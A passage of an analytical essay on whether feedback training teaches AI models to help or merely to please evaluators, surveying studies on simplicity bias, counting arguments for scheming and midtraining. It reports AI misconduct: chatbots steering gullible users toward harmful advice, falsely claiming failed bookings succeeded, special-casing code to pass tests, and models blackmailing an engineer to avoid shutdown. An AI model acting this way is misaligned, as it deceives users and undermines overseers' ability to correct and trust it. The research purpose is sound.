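The chatbot learned to give different people the answers that each would rate highly, but it may not have learned to please. It would behave the same way if it had only learned to encourage users whose profiles look gullible and advise the rest. A follow-up experiment by Williams and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They made half the users gameable and replaced the character traits that had signalled gullibility with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour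 even faster than it had with the gullible profiles. Liking red is no reason to want bad advice, so at least here the chatbot could have relied on the colour without understanding what the user wanted.

The chatbot targeted gameable users less precisely when users were hard to tell apart. In two other follow-ups, one with only subtle differences between users' first messages and one with none, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Some users who gave good feedback therefore got bad advice because of other users' feedback.

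Attempts to clean up the feedback had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. But in one setting, the chatbot booked tickets through a faulty tool, and without the filter it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Training with the filter stopped these lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. Filtered data can therefore look better partly because the errors left in it are the hardest to detect.

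The users in all these experiments were simulated, and the gameable ones rewarded harm more consistently than real people probably would. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can't target an individual annotator's weaknesses. It can still learn weaknesses that annotators share.

### Correct answers with tainted reasoning

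*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the study in which models cheated more after training on honest code, raises a different problem from the flawed scores discussed so far. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by special-casing the code, for example by making it recognise the input in the wrong test and return the output that test expected. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions.

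The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and chose one that didn't cheat, dropping the problem if all ten cheated. They used a language model to identify the solutions that cheated, then checked by hand and removed two or three that it had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction to cheat.

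On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before training. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, cheating went down. They also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less afterwards, unlike GPT-4o. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

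GPT-4o-mini moved towards test-passing even though the answers in its training data were honest solutions, which fail the incorrect test. A model aiming only to pass the tests would not have written those answers, so this result is stranger than it would be if the answers had fit both aims equally well.

The most likely explanation is in the reasoning in the training data. After readers asked, the researchers counted how often it mentioned the tests. Half of the samples mentioned a test case, 20% noted that a test was wrong, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Some discussed special-casing the code before rejecting the idea.

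Critics took this to mean that the data had never been clean, because the instruction to cheat had influenced the reasoning and filtering the answers alone couldn't remove that influence. One commenter advised treating everything a model writes under such an instruction as contaminated. Another gave an 80% chance that removing the solutions with a stated intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect on models other than GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers replied with a similar prediction that halving the number of solutions that mentioned tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the others.

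The critics are probably right about much of the effect. Their reading also fits the results for GPT-4.1, which already cheated often and so had less to learn from the reasoning and more from the honest answers. Training on the answers alone would test their reading most directly, but the study doesn't report such a test. The reasoning may not explain the whole effect in GPT-4o-mini, because models sometimes pick up traits from text written by a copy of themselves even when the text doesn't visibly express those traits.

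If the critics are right, the claim that "the feedback was always right" has to apply to the written reasoning as well as the final answer. But if the evaluator also scores the reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that the evaluator likes.

The experiment was also unusual, because developers don't normally tell a model to cheat and then delete the instruction before training on the results. The researchers say this almost certainly isn't why today's leading models cheat on tests. Their result shows that correct final answers aren't always enough, but we can't tell from it how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

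### What it costs to keep only the certain cases

One way to get closer to perfect feedback is to throw out every case the evaluator isn't sure about. Suppose the engineer has scored 10,000 pieces of code and has doubts about 1,500 of them, mostly long programs. Dropping these leaves 8,500 scores she would defend, but very little of the kind of code she makes mistakes on.

Errors tend to cluster in hard cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. A developer who removed the problems where this checker was unreliable would have been left with mostly easy ones.

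Removing the doubtful cases isn't enough either, because the engineer can be confident and wrong, for example when an adversary has hidden a flaw well. To rule out such mistakes, she would have to keep only programs so simple that nothing could be hidden in them. The alternative is to pay for better judgements, for example by having a second engineer run and test every program, but that gets expensive with thousands of programs.

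Cutting the hard cases removes her systematic mistakes on long programs, but users will still bring long programs to the assistant, and those now fall outside its training distribution. Christiano's original proposal accepted the same tradeoff by excluding from training the questions where people would most need the AI's help.

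## Whether a bias towards simplicity favours helping

Suppose the developers have done all this checking, and approval and helpfulness do agree throughout training. The two motives then earn equal scores, and the training method's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Many people expect that bias to favour helping. Learning methods are biased towards simple solutions, and trying to give the right answer looks simpler than trying to give the answer someone else will approve.

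The code-checking assistant gives us good reason to think that a bias towards simplicity favours helping. The assistant has to check the code whether it helps or pleases, but to please it must also represent the engineer, predict what she will say and answer with that prediction. These extra steps never change an answer in training. They use weights and computation that could go towards checking code, so a training method that economises on either should remove them. Developers rely on the same bias whenever they trust a network not to start giving nonsense answers in a particular year.

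There is good evidence that training prefers simple solutions of some kind. Whether helping is the simpler solution is much less clear.

### What three bits are worth

Imagine writing out each possible solution as a string of binary digits, or bits. One standard way of turning simplicity into probability gives a solution of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves the weight. If helping takes 3 fewer bits than pleasing, the starting odds are:

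2^−L / 2^−(L + 3) = 2³ = 8 to 1

If helping and pleasing are the only candidate motives, helping starts with a probability of 89%. Both motives fit the training record equally well, so the record doesn't change these odds.

Normally, such a small head start wouldn't matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as something that looks for the shortest total description of its training data. The description has to include the model itself, plus whatever extra bits the model's imperfect predictions make necessary. For N training cases:

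total cost = length of the model + N × average extra bits per case

Suppose the engineer makes patterned mistakes, and predicting them saves the pleasing assistant 0.01 bits per case (an invented figure). After 10,000 cases it has saved 100 bits, far more than the helping assistant's 3-bit head start. If the engineer makes no mistakes, both assistants predict the feedback equally well, so the 3 bits favour the helping assistant however many cases there are.

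The length of a solution depends on the language used to write it. One language might have a short word for "correct" and need a long phrase for "what the engineer would say", and another might have the reverse. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that anyone can swap an encoding that makes a hypothesis short for one that makes it long. They conclude that no model is simpler than another in every encoding.

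More feedback can't remove the effect of the choice of language, because the feedback fits helping and pleasing equally well. People often dismiss this effect because switching languages changes description lengths by no more than a constant, which enough data will outweigh, but that requires data that favour one hypothesis over the other. A switch that moves the gap in length by 6 bits turns odds of 8 to 1 for helping into 8 to 1 against. The relevant language is the network's own, which is determined by what its architecture, starting weights and training method make easy to express.

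### A model that already predicts people

A language model reads an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it feedback, so it has already learned a lot about what people say and conclude. This casts doubt on the assumption, in the argument for helping, that an assistant has to build its model of the engineer specially.

Christiano argued in 2021 that pleasing could be the simpler motive. A model that understands the world well enough to predict people already has most of what it needs to predict the answers in its training data. It only has to find that prediction and output it. To answer honestly, it has to translate its knowledge of the world into human language, and the rules for doing so may be long. For illustration, he supposed that pleasing takes 1,000 bits on top of the model's knowledge of the world and honest answering takes 10,000. If training followed the 2^−L rule,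 where L is the length in bits, the gap of 9,000 bits would leave honesty with no realistic chance.

Each argument assumes that the assistant already has what one motive needs and would have to add something for the other. The argument for helping assumes that the assistant can already judge the code, so pleasing the engineer would require adding a model of the engineer. In Christiano's argument, the model of people is already there and helping requires adding the translation. A language model that can discuss bugs probably has some usable representation of "this code is wrong" as well as some idea of how engineers react to code. If both are ready to use, the difference in simplicity between the two motives could be small and could favour either one.

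### Penalising complexity

Developers can also deliberately add a preference for simplicity. Christiano and colleagues considered this for the reporter in the SmartVault, the AI-run vault with the diamond. Training would minimise the reporter's errors plus a penalty for complexity. Since neither the direct translator nor the human simulator makes errors in training, the choice between them would depend only on the penalty. Common techniques such as weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, may already work a bit like this.

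At first sight, the penalty on complexity favours honesty. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate to each other, and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations. Developers could increase this difference in complexity by training a reporter to answer only one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need very few rules, while the simulator would still need nearly all of the world model and the reasoning procedure.

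Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends on the person's model of the world, which stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator's rules may get longer, because they have to connect the person's concepts to more and more unfamiliar ones. Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits and the translator takes 10,000 for every layer of abstraction between the person's concepts and the predictor's (invented numbers again). With three layers, the translator takes 30,000 bits, so a bias towards simplicity favours it. With six, it takes 60,000, so the bias favours the simulator, even though the person and the training questions are the same.

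For instance, someone might ask how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the rule for finding people may be fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields.

Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, and that the physical world has a limited number of layers. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one coherent counterexample was enough for them to reject a penalty. The example matters less for predicting what will probably happen. The penalty could work well for an assistant that thinks about code in terms of loops and variables, much as engineers do. But Christiano and colleagues thought translation might already be complicated for the models of 2021, because researchers could recognise some of what went on inside those models but couldn't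 make sense of much of the rest.

### Penalising computation

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about a penalty on computation. The human simulator has to reason through the person's model of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look the answer up because the predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault.

Looking up an answer in the predictor also takes computation. If the predictor's network of variables has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to read many of them to answer any question. But a bigger predictor also does more of the computation in advance, so the translator's advantage might last as the predictor grows.

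The counterexample this time is a set of easy training questions. If a person's reasoning about the training scenes is simple enough to copy exactly, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation per answer, while the translator needs more as the predictor grows, so eventually the simulator needs less. Adding very hard questions might not help, because both reporters could fail on them, for example when asked to work out a message from its encrypted form. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of questions would give the translator a big enough advantage, and left this for further research.

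This counterexample is a particular problem for anyone relying on a never-mistaken evaluator. One way to avoid mistakes is to keep only the cases the engineer is sure about, and her reasoning in those cases is likely to be short and easy to imitate. Dropping the other cases could therefore reduce the computation that pleasing requires.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter for using the predictor's later calculations. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after he leaves. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has calculated it. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated the rest of the video to determine whether a person would notice.

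However, a reporter can sometimes work out what a person will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose the robber first tampers with the camera, so skilfully that nobody will ever find out, and will take the diamond only if he can do it undetected. The reporter can answer "the diamond is safe" at once, because the person will believe that whatever the robber does next. If such shortcuts ever save time in training, the penalty can favour a reporter that uses them. Similarly, a code checker under time pressure might learn to stop as soon as it has determined that the engineer would approve, which would always be the right place to stop on her training code.

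A penalty on computation most clearly disfavours a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, because such a model has to keep checking whether to stop cooperating. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure. A model that wants approval for its own sake avoids most of this reasoning, so the penalty affects it much less.

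### Three things people mean by "simple"

In these arguments, "simple" means at least three different things, which can conflict. For example, a program that finds primes by testing every possible divisor is short but slow, while a stored list of primes is long but quick to consult.

| What is small | It favours helping if | It favours pleasing if |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the goal | the task has a short definition | helpfulness is hard to define and approval is easy |
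| The change to the weights | the model already acts on its own judgement of what would help | the model already acts on predictions of what people will approve |
| The computation per answer | the model's own judgement is quicker to reach than a prediction of the evaluator's | the model can predict the evaluator's verdict without finishing its own analysis |

For a narrow task, helping may be as simple to describe as pleasing the evaluator. "The program returns the largest number in the list" is about as simple as "the engineer approves". Helping is harder to describe for a general assistant, because what helps one user may harm another. Approval is then easier to describe if the evaluator is a particular automatic test that produces a number. But if the evaluator is a thoughtful person, a full description of what she approves may have to include most of what makes an answer helpful.

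The size of the change to the weights matters because gradient descent starts from the network's existing weights. If the network already has most of a motive with a long description, that motive may need a smaller change than one with a short description. Two developers who use identical feedback could therefore produce AIs with different motives if they start from different models.

Of the measures of simplicity, computation most often favours helping, because a model that uses its own judgement directly doesn't have to reason about the evaluator. That advantage depends on how many steps the model can take. A network's fixed number of layers limits the steps it can take to produce each word, but a model that writes out its reasoning can take many more. It may therefore have more than enough steps to reason about the evaluator, unless training penalises long reasoning.

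### How much simpler one goal can be than another

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith tries to estimate how large a difference in simplicity could be. He compares three kinds of model that score well in training. *Training saints* correspond roughly to models that help, *reward-on-the-episode seekers* to models that please for its own sake, and *schemers* to models that please in order to gain power later.

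A concept such as honesty can't take up much of a large model. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (weights), and at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model contains at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up about a million parameters at most, or one millionth of the model.

A model would save even less by pursuing a different goal. To seek approval deliberately, it has to understand what its evaluator is looking for, so it needs the concept of honesty anyway. The only difference is in how many parameters it takes to make one concept rather than another guide the model's behaviour. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once a mind has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters.

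He then roughly estimates how many more parameters it takes to point at a concept of average simplicity than at the simplest one. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, then 50 bits are enough to give each its own label. At one parameter per bit, the difference is at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on why training prefers simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses, which raises the score. In that case, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would barely raise the score. But training may also favour simple functions before the scores have had any effect. If it followed the 2^−L rule, a 50-bit advantage would mean odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. I doubt that gradient descent follows the rule so exactly that 50 bits, let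 alone 3, would determine what a network of this size learns.

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that the model understands how its developers are training it. A model without that understanding would have to learn about its evaluator before it could try to please her, and that knowledge would take many more bits to encode than a 50-bit label. The simplicity argument for helping is therefore stronger for a narrow code checker than for a general assistant that knows a lot about AI training.

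### Counting goals

Another argument is based on how many goals there are, rather than how simple they are. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to score well in training, while far fewer goals would make it helpful for the sake of helping. Other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer than a model that values helping for its own sake. The argument gives no reason to expect a model that values pleasing for its own sake, since pleasing is about as specific a goal as helping.

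Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and an astronomical number of functions give the right sums for the 992 examples and nonsense for the rest. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the functions that fit the examples also get most of the other sums right. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, yet networks trained on this problem do generalise.

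They add that training can reach the bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks got near-perfect scores in training and less than 53% on the test, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same data passed close to such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5% on the test. So we can't predict much about how often training finds bad solutions from how many there are.

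One problem is that there is no single right way to count motives. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, someone who counts "helping" and "pleasing" as two motives gets even odds, while someone who counts every long-term goal separately gets long odds against helping. The post still treats counting as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further it is from how training actually works.

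Defenders of counting can reasonably reply that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", as one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay puts it. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and there are many ways to fill in the blank. If one weights each solution by its simplicity before counting, the count no longer predicts that networks will fail at addition. But the result then depends mostly on the weights, which have to come from the network's actual inductive bias, and the dispute is about what that bias is.

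Taking simplicity seriously also leads to odd predictions. Carlsmith notes that if training selected the simplest possible long-term goal, the model might aim to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. He is sceptical of such predictions and gives simplicity little independent weight.

The addition example is also limited because a network that can't add fails on new sums of the ordinary kind, so its developers will find out, while a code checker that aims to please passes every test on new code of the ordinary kind. Belrose and Pope are right that neural networks have a strong bias towards solutions that work on new data, but helping and pleasing both work on new data from the training distribution. The bias that rules out networks that can't add may therefore not favour either.

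People who know these arguments well disagree widely about how likely scheming is. Carlsmith put the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods. Belrose and Pope put the chance of future AIs spontaneously becoming schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Both estimates leave out models that want approval for its own sake, so neither covers pleasing in general.

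### What experiments show about neural networks

There is evidence that several kinds of neural network favour simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights and looked at which Boolean function (a function of yes-or-no inputs) it computed. Simple functions came up more often than complex ones, with different ways of choosing the weights. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, typically learn patterns that depend on a few inputs before patterns that depend on many.

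A preference for simplicity doesn't always lead to the intended solution. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions an AI that learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise treats the effect of simplicity as varying between types of image task.

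Marty and colleagues ran the most precise test of when simplicity helps. Their networks had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, a colour and a small watermark. The shape determined the answer. The colour often went with the answer and was easy to learn, but it was less reliable than the shape. The watermark, drawn from a set of random patterns, was very informative, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it.

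In one version, networks with little training data relied on colour, and those with more data relied on shape instead. In another, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermark once they had enough data. With little data, the bias towards simplicity therefore made networks rely on the wrong feature in the first version but kept them from relying on the watermark in the second. Marty and colleagues used their cost formula to predict how much data a network would need to switch, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual amounts.

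In these experiments, networks switched because one clue predicted the answers better than another. When helping and pleasing fit the data equally well, the formula gives no reason to expect a switch, however much data the network is trained on, because whichever is simpler for the network at the start stays simpler.

Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a mathematical result about a simple case, linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. If several settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

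Suppose such a model starts with weights of zero and has two inputs. One, h, is +1 if the code is correct and −1 if it isn't. The other, a, is +1 if the engineer would approve the code and −1 if she wouldn't. In training, h and a are always equal, and the model has to output their shared value. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 does this. The smallest such pair is ½ and ½, so the model learns an even mixture of helping and pleasing.

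Now suppose the model receives the engineer's opinion on a larger scale, as 2a. The smallest weights that fit are 0.2 for h and 0.4 for 2a, so approval now determines 80% of the output. If the model later sees flawed code that the engineer would approve, h is −1 and 2a is +2, so the output is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and the model classifies the code as correct. If the scale of a had been halved instead of doubled, the model would classify the code as flawed. The labels, task and learning rule are the same in both cases, but the model relies more on whichever input is more prominent in its representation.

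A chatbot is far more complicated than this, but the example shows that a preference for simplicity can favour either motive, or a mixture. It also shows that a name like "simplicity" can mislead, because a small norm is not a sign of honesty. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a broader version of this point about explanations of deep learning. Classical theory includes proofs that a model is likely to do as well on new data as it did in training if the learner chose it from a sufficiently restricted class. The theory gives no such guarantee for choosing the simplest individual model that fits, and they know of no theorem that does. Even the guarantee for restricted classes covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training data, where helping and pleasing agree.

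Experiments showing that networks tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones don't yet show whether a network would learn to help or to please. A helping assistant and a pleasing assistant give the same answers on the training cases, but they differ in how they compute those answers and in what they would answer elsewhere. Using the bias towards simplicity to predict which one a network would learn requires measuring how complex each assistant is as a whole. The two share an enormous amount of knowledge about code and language, and the difference between them may be tiny by comparison.

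Developers could adapt Marty and colleagues' method to measure whether helping or pleasing is simpler for a model to learn. Marty and colleagues counted a clue as simple if a network could learn it from few examples when the other clues were useless. Developers could take programs with planted flaws, train one copy of a model to report the flaws and another to predict that the engineer will miss them, and see which copy needs fewer examples. The result would hold only for the model they started with. Marty and colleagues started from random weights, and they expect some complex solutions to be much easier to learn for a model that has already had some training.

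## Whether earlier training settles the motive

Developers almost never start feedback training from random weights. By the time the engineer scores her first verdict, the model behind the code-checking assistant has already been trained on much of the internet, including many accounts of people helping one another and probably some of what its developers have written about how they want it to behave. So someone could accept that helping and pleasing earn equal scores under correct feedback and still expect the model to end up with a helping motive. On this view, earlier training already favours helping, and feedback that never favours pleasing won't reverse that.

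For this reply to work, earlier training has to favour helping, and its influence has to last through the feedback.

### What a model learns before the feedback

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text. Some developers add *midtraining*, which continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. *Fine-tuning* then teaches the model to act as an assistant. The model either imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or produces its own answers and receives scores for them (reinforcement learning). The engineer gives feedback during fine-tuning.

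*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. The researchers trained several fairly small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI, and 9% when they instead added documents about AIs behaving well, amounting to about 1% of the text.

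The two models still behaved differently after identical fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model earlier trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model earlier trained on ordinary text.

Early training text can have a lasting effect, but it needn't favour the motive that developers want. In this experiment, ordinary web text about AI made behaviour worse. The effect can also reverse after fine-tuning. A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs behaved worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning and better after it.

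In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When placed in charge of an email account, the model seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. It behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude.

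The researchers then trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs acting well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This result is relevant to the never-mistaken evaluator because her feedback also doesn't cover some cases, namely those where helping and pleasing call for different actions.

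Researchers disagree about whether such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects in their study survived reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning. The documents still affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions like Tice and colleagues'. They made no consistent difference in more realistic chats and agent tasks, and on some tests the version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better than the version trained on documents about good ones.

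The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. The documents also differed.

### The same examples, opposite motives

None of these experiments gave a model feedback that fitted two motives equally well and then tested which one it learned. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test, using an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A clerk can choose by profit, taking the crew with the lowest total price, or follow a charter that ignores price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. The clerk then picks the qualifying crew with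 the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties.

One training example is a five-day voyage for three sailors, with a difficulty of 4. Only one of the five crews, Kest, has a skill of 4 or more, so the charter requires choosing Kest. Kest is also the most profitable choice, because its fees come to 405 coins, against 510 for the next cheapest crew. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the charter would still require choosing it, but another crew would be more profitable.

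The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. One copy went through midtraining on about 47,000 manuals, incident reports and other documents about clerks who aim to apply the charter exactly. A second copy trained on a similar number of documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third trained only on unrelated text. All three then learned to follow instructions and trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the most profitable crew was always the one required under the charter.

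Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the charter and profit selected different crews. They also repeated the last stage of training after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones where the two rules conflicted. In these replacements, the answer followed the motive opposite to the one in the documents. For the model that had read unrelated text, they tried both motives.

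| Midtraining documents | After ambiguous examples only | After replacing 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% charter, 7% profit | with profit examples: 13% charter, 82% profit |
| Profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | with charter examples: 38% charter, 46% profit |
| Unrelated text | 37% charter, 55% profit | with profit examples: 5% charter, 92% profit; with charter examples: 77% charter, 9% profit |

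(In the remaining cases the model chose some other crew or gave an unusable answer.)

Training on the ambiguous examples strengthened the models' existing tendencies. Before this training, the model that had read about the charter chose the charter's crew in only 33% of conflict cases, and the one that had read about profit chose profit's crew in 30%. After both models trained on identical examples, these figures rose to 90% and 92%. Some of the rise came from learning to answer in the right format. But the rise also fits Mallen and Shlegeris's account, in which training strengthens whatever computation led to the right answer, since that computation could differ between the two models.

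However, the documents gave the models more than a description of a motive. About half of them worked through specific cases, and Baines and colleagues think these probably included cases where the charter and profit conflict. After the ambiguous examples, a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, followed the charter 65% of the time if it had been trained on charter documents with worked cases, 37% if the documents only described the practice, and 22% if it had been trained on unrelated text. So a developer who describes the helping motive without showing how it applies when helping and pleasing conflict should expect a weaker effect. The documents had no effect on the smallest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters.

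### How little contrary data it takes

The 2% of contrary examples reversed the charter model's preference but not the profit model's, although Baines and colleagues describe them as reversing both. The profit model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, and far more often than the model that had read unrelated text and trained on the same contrary examples. About five times as much midtraining on charter documents protected the charter model only a little, raising the share of conflict cases in which it followed the charter from 13% to 17%.

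The 164 contrary examples could outweigh tens of thousands of documents because the other 8,028 examples did nothing to oppose them. Suppose each contrary example multiplies the odds of profit over the charter by 1.1, and each ambiguous example leaves the odds unchanged. Together, the 164 contrary examples multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million. Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation helps explain why a small share of the data can decide the outcome when the rest favours neither motive.

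The contrary examples are like an evaluator's patterned mistakes. If the engineer approves of the wrong answer in 2% of cases, and those cases share some feature, a helping motive could lose the advantage that earlier training gave it, just as the charter did. Anyone who relies on earlier training therefore still has to show that approval and helpfulness agreed throughout the feedback. Asking the model about its values is a poor substitute, because the charter model described and endorsed the charter about equally well with and without the contrary examples.

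### Reinforcement learning and undemonstrated rules

Those results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies answers. The engineer's feedback is closer to reinforcement learning, where the evidence for a head start is weaker. Baines and colleagues tried both methods on another model, Gemma 4 26B, using ambiguous cases. They put the advantage of charter documents over unrelated text at 34% with supervised fine-tuning and 8% with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, both models chose profit more often than the charter.

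Both motives earned full marks, so the scores did not favor either one. Perhaps adding up prices is simpler for the model than applying several rules in order. If so, the training method's inductive bias had more influence than the documents.

The researchers also let the models write out their reasoning first. With this change, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and that advantage shrank slightly during it. The charter model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases from the documents, and then chose the profitable crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

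They also asked whether a model that learns some of the charter from examples will follow the rest because it has read about the charter. This time every example followed the charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing a crew never decided the answer. In tests where one of those two rules did decide the answer, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after reading about it, against 19% after reading unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%, so neither model had simply adopted "follow the charter" as a general aim.

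In an experiment with an invented programming language, "Python 4", GLM-4.5-Air read documents about the language and then trained on correct programs that demonstrated four of its rules. On problems testing four other rules, it used the correct rule 75% of the time before seeing the programs and 50% after about a thousand of them. Training on correct answers had weakened habits that none of those answers contradicted. If a helping motive can fade in the same way, a developer can't assume that it will survive feedback just because the feedback never penalizes it.

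These results come mostly from single training runs in two invented settings, and Baines and colleagues expect leading developers to have better methods than the published ones they used. But the results show that the effect of midtraining depends heavily on the training that follows it.

### Explaining the intended behaviour first

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents describing the behaviour their developers wanted, fine-tuned them on examples of it, then tested them on scenarios like the blackmail one. According to Baines and colleagues, who re-ran parts of the work, Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68% of tests without this training, 48% after the examples alone and 5% after both the documents and the examples. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54%, 14% and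 7%.

Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released. They found the same large benefit from the documents for Qwen2.5, where misbehaviour fell from 48% to 3%, but for Qwen3 it fell only from 14% to 11%.

They also replaced 2% of the examples with ones showing the opposite behaviour. Qwen2.5 then misbehaved in 31% of tests if it had read the documents and 65% if it hadn't. That is more resistance than the charter model showed, perhaps because the remaining examples demonstrated the intended behaviour, whereas the clerk's were neutral. With 20% contrary examples, the model that had read the documents misbehaved in 67% of tests, about as often as with no such training.

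Another experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to the choice between helping and pleasing. They first trained some models on documents connecting a taste for cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents connecting it with America. They then fine-tuned both groups to favour cream cheese, a preference that could express more than one underlying value. If the documents affected what the models learned from the cheese examples, those examples should have made the first group value affordability more in general and the second group more pro-American.

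However, reading about America could make a model more pro-American without any cheese examples. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, they therefore calculated:

(effect of the documents with the cheese examples) − (effect of the documents without them)

A positive result means the documents and examples together had a larger effect than their separate effects combined. Of the twelve results, two for each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Explaining a behaviour in advance can affect what a model learns from examples of it, but it doesn't do so reliably, at least with models of this size.

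### From charters to approval

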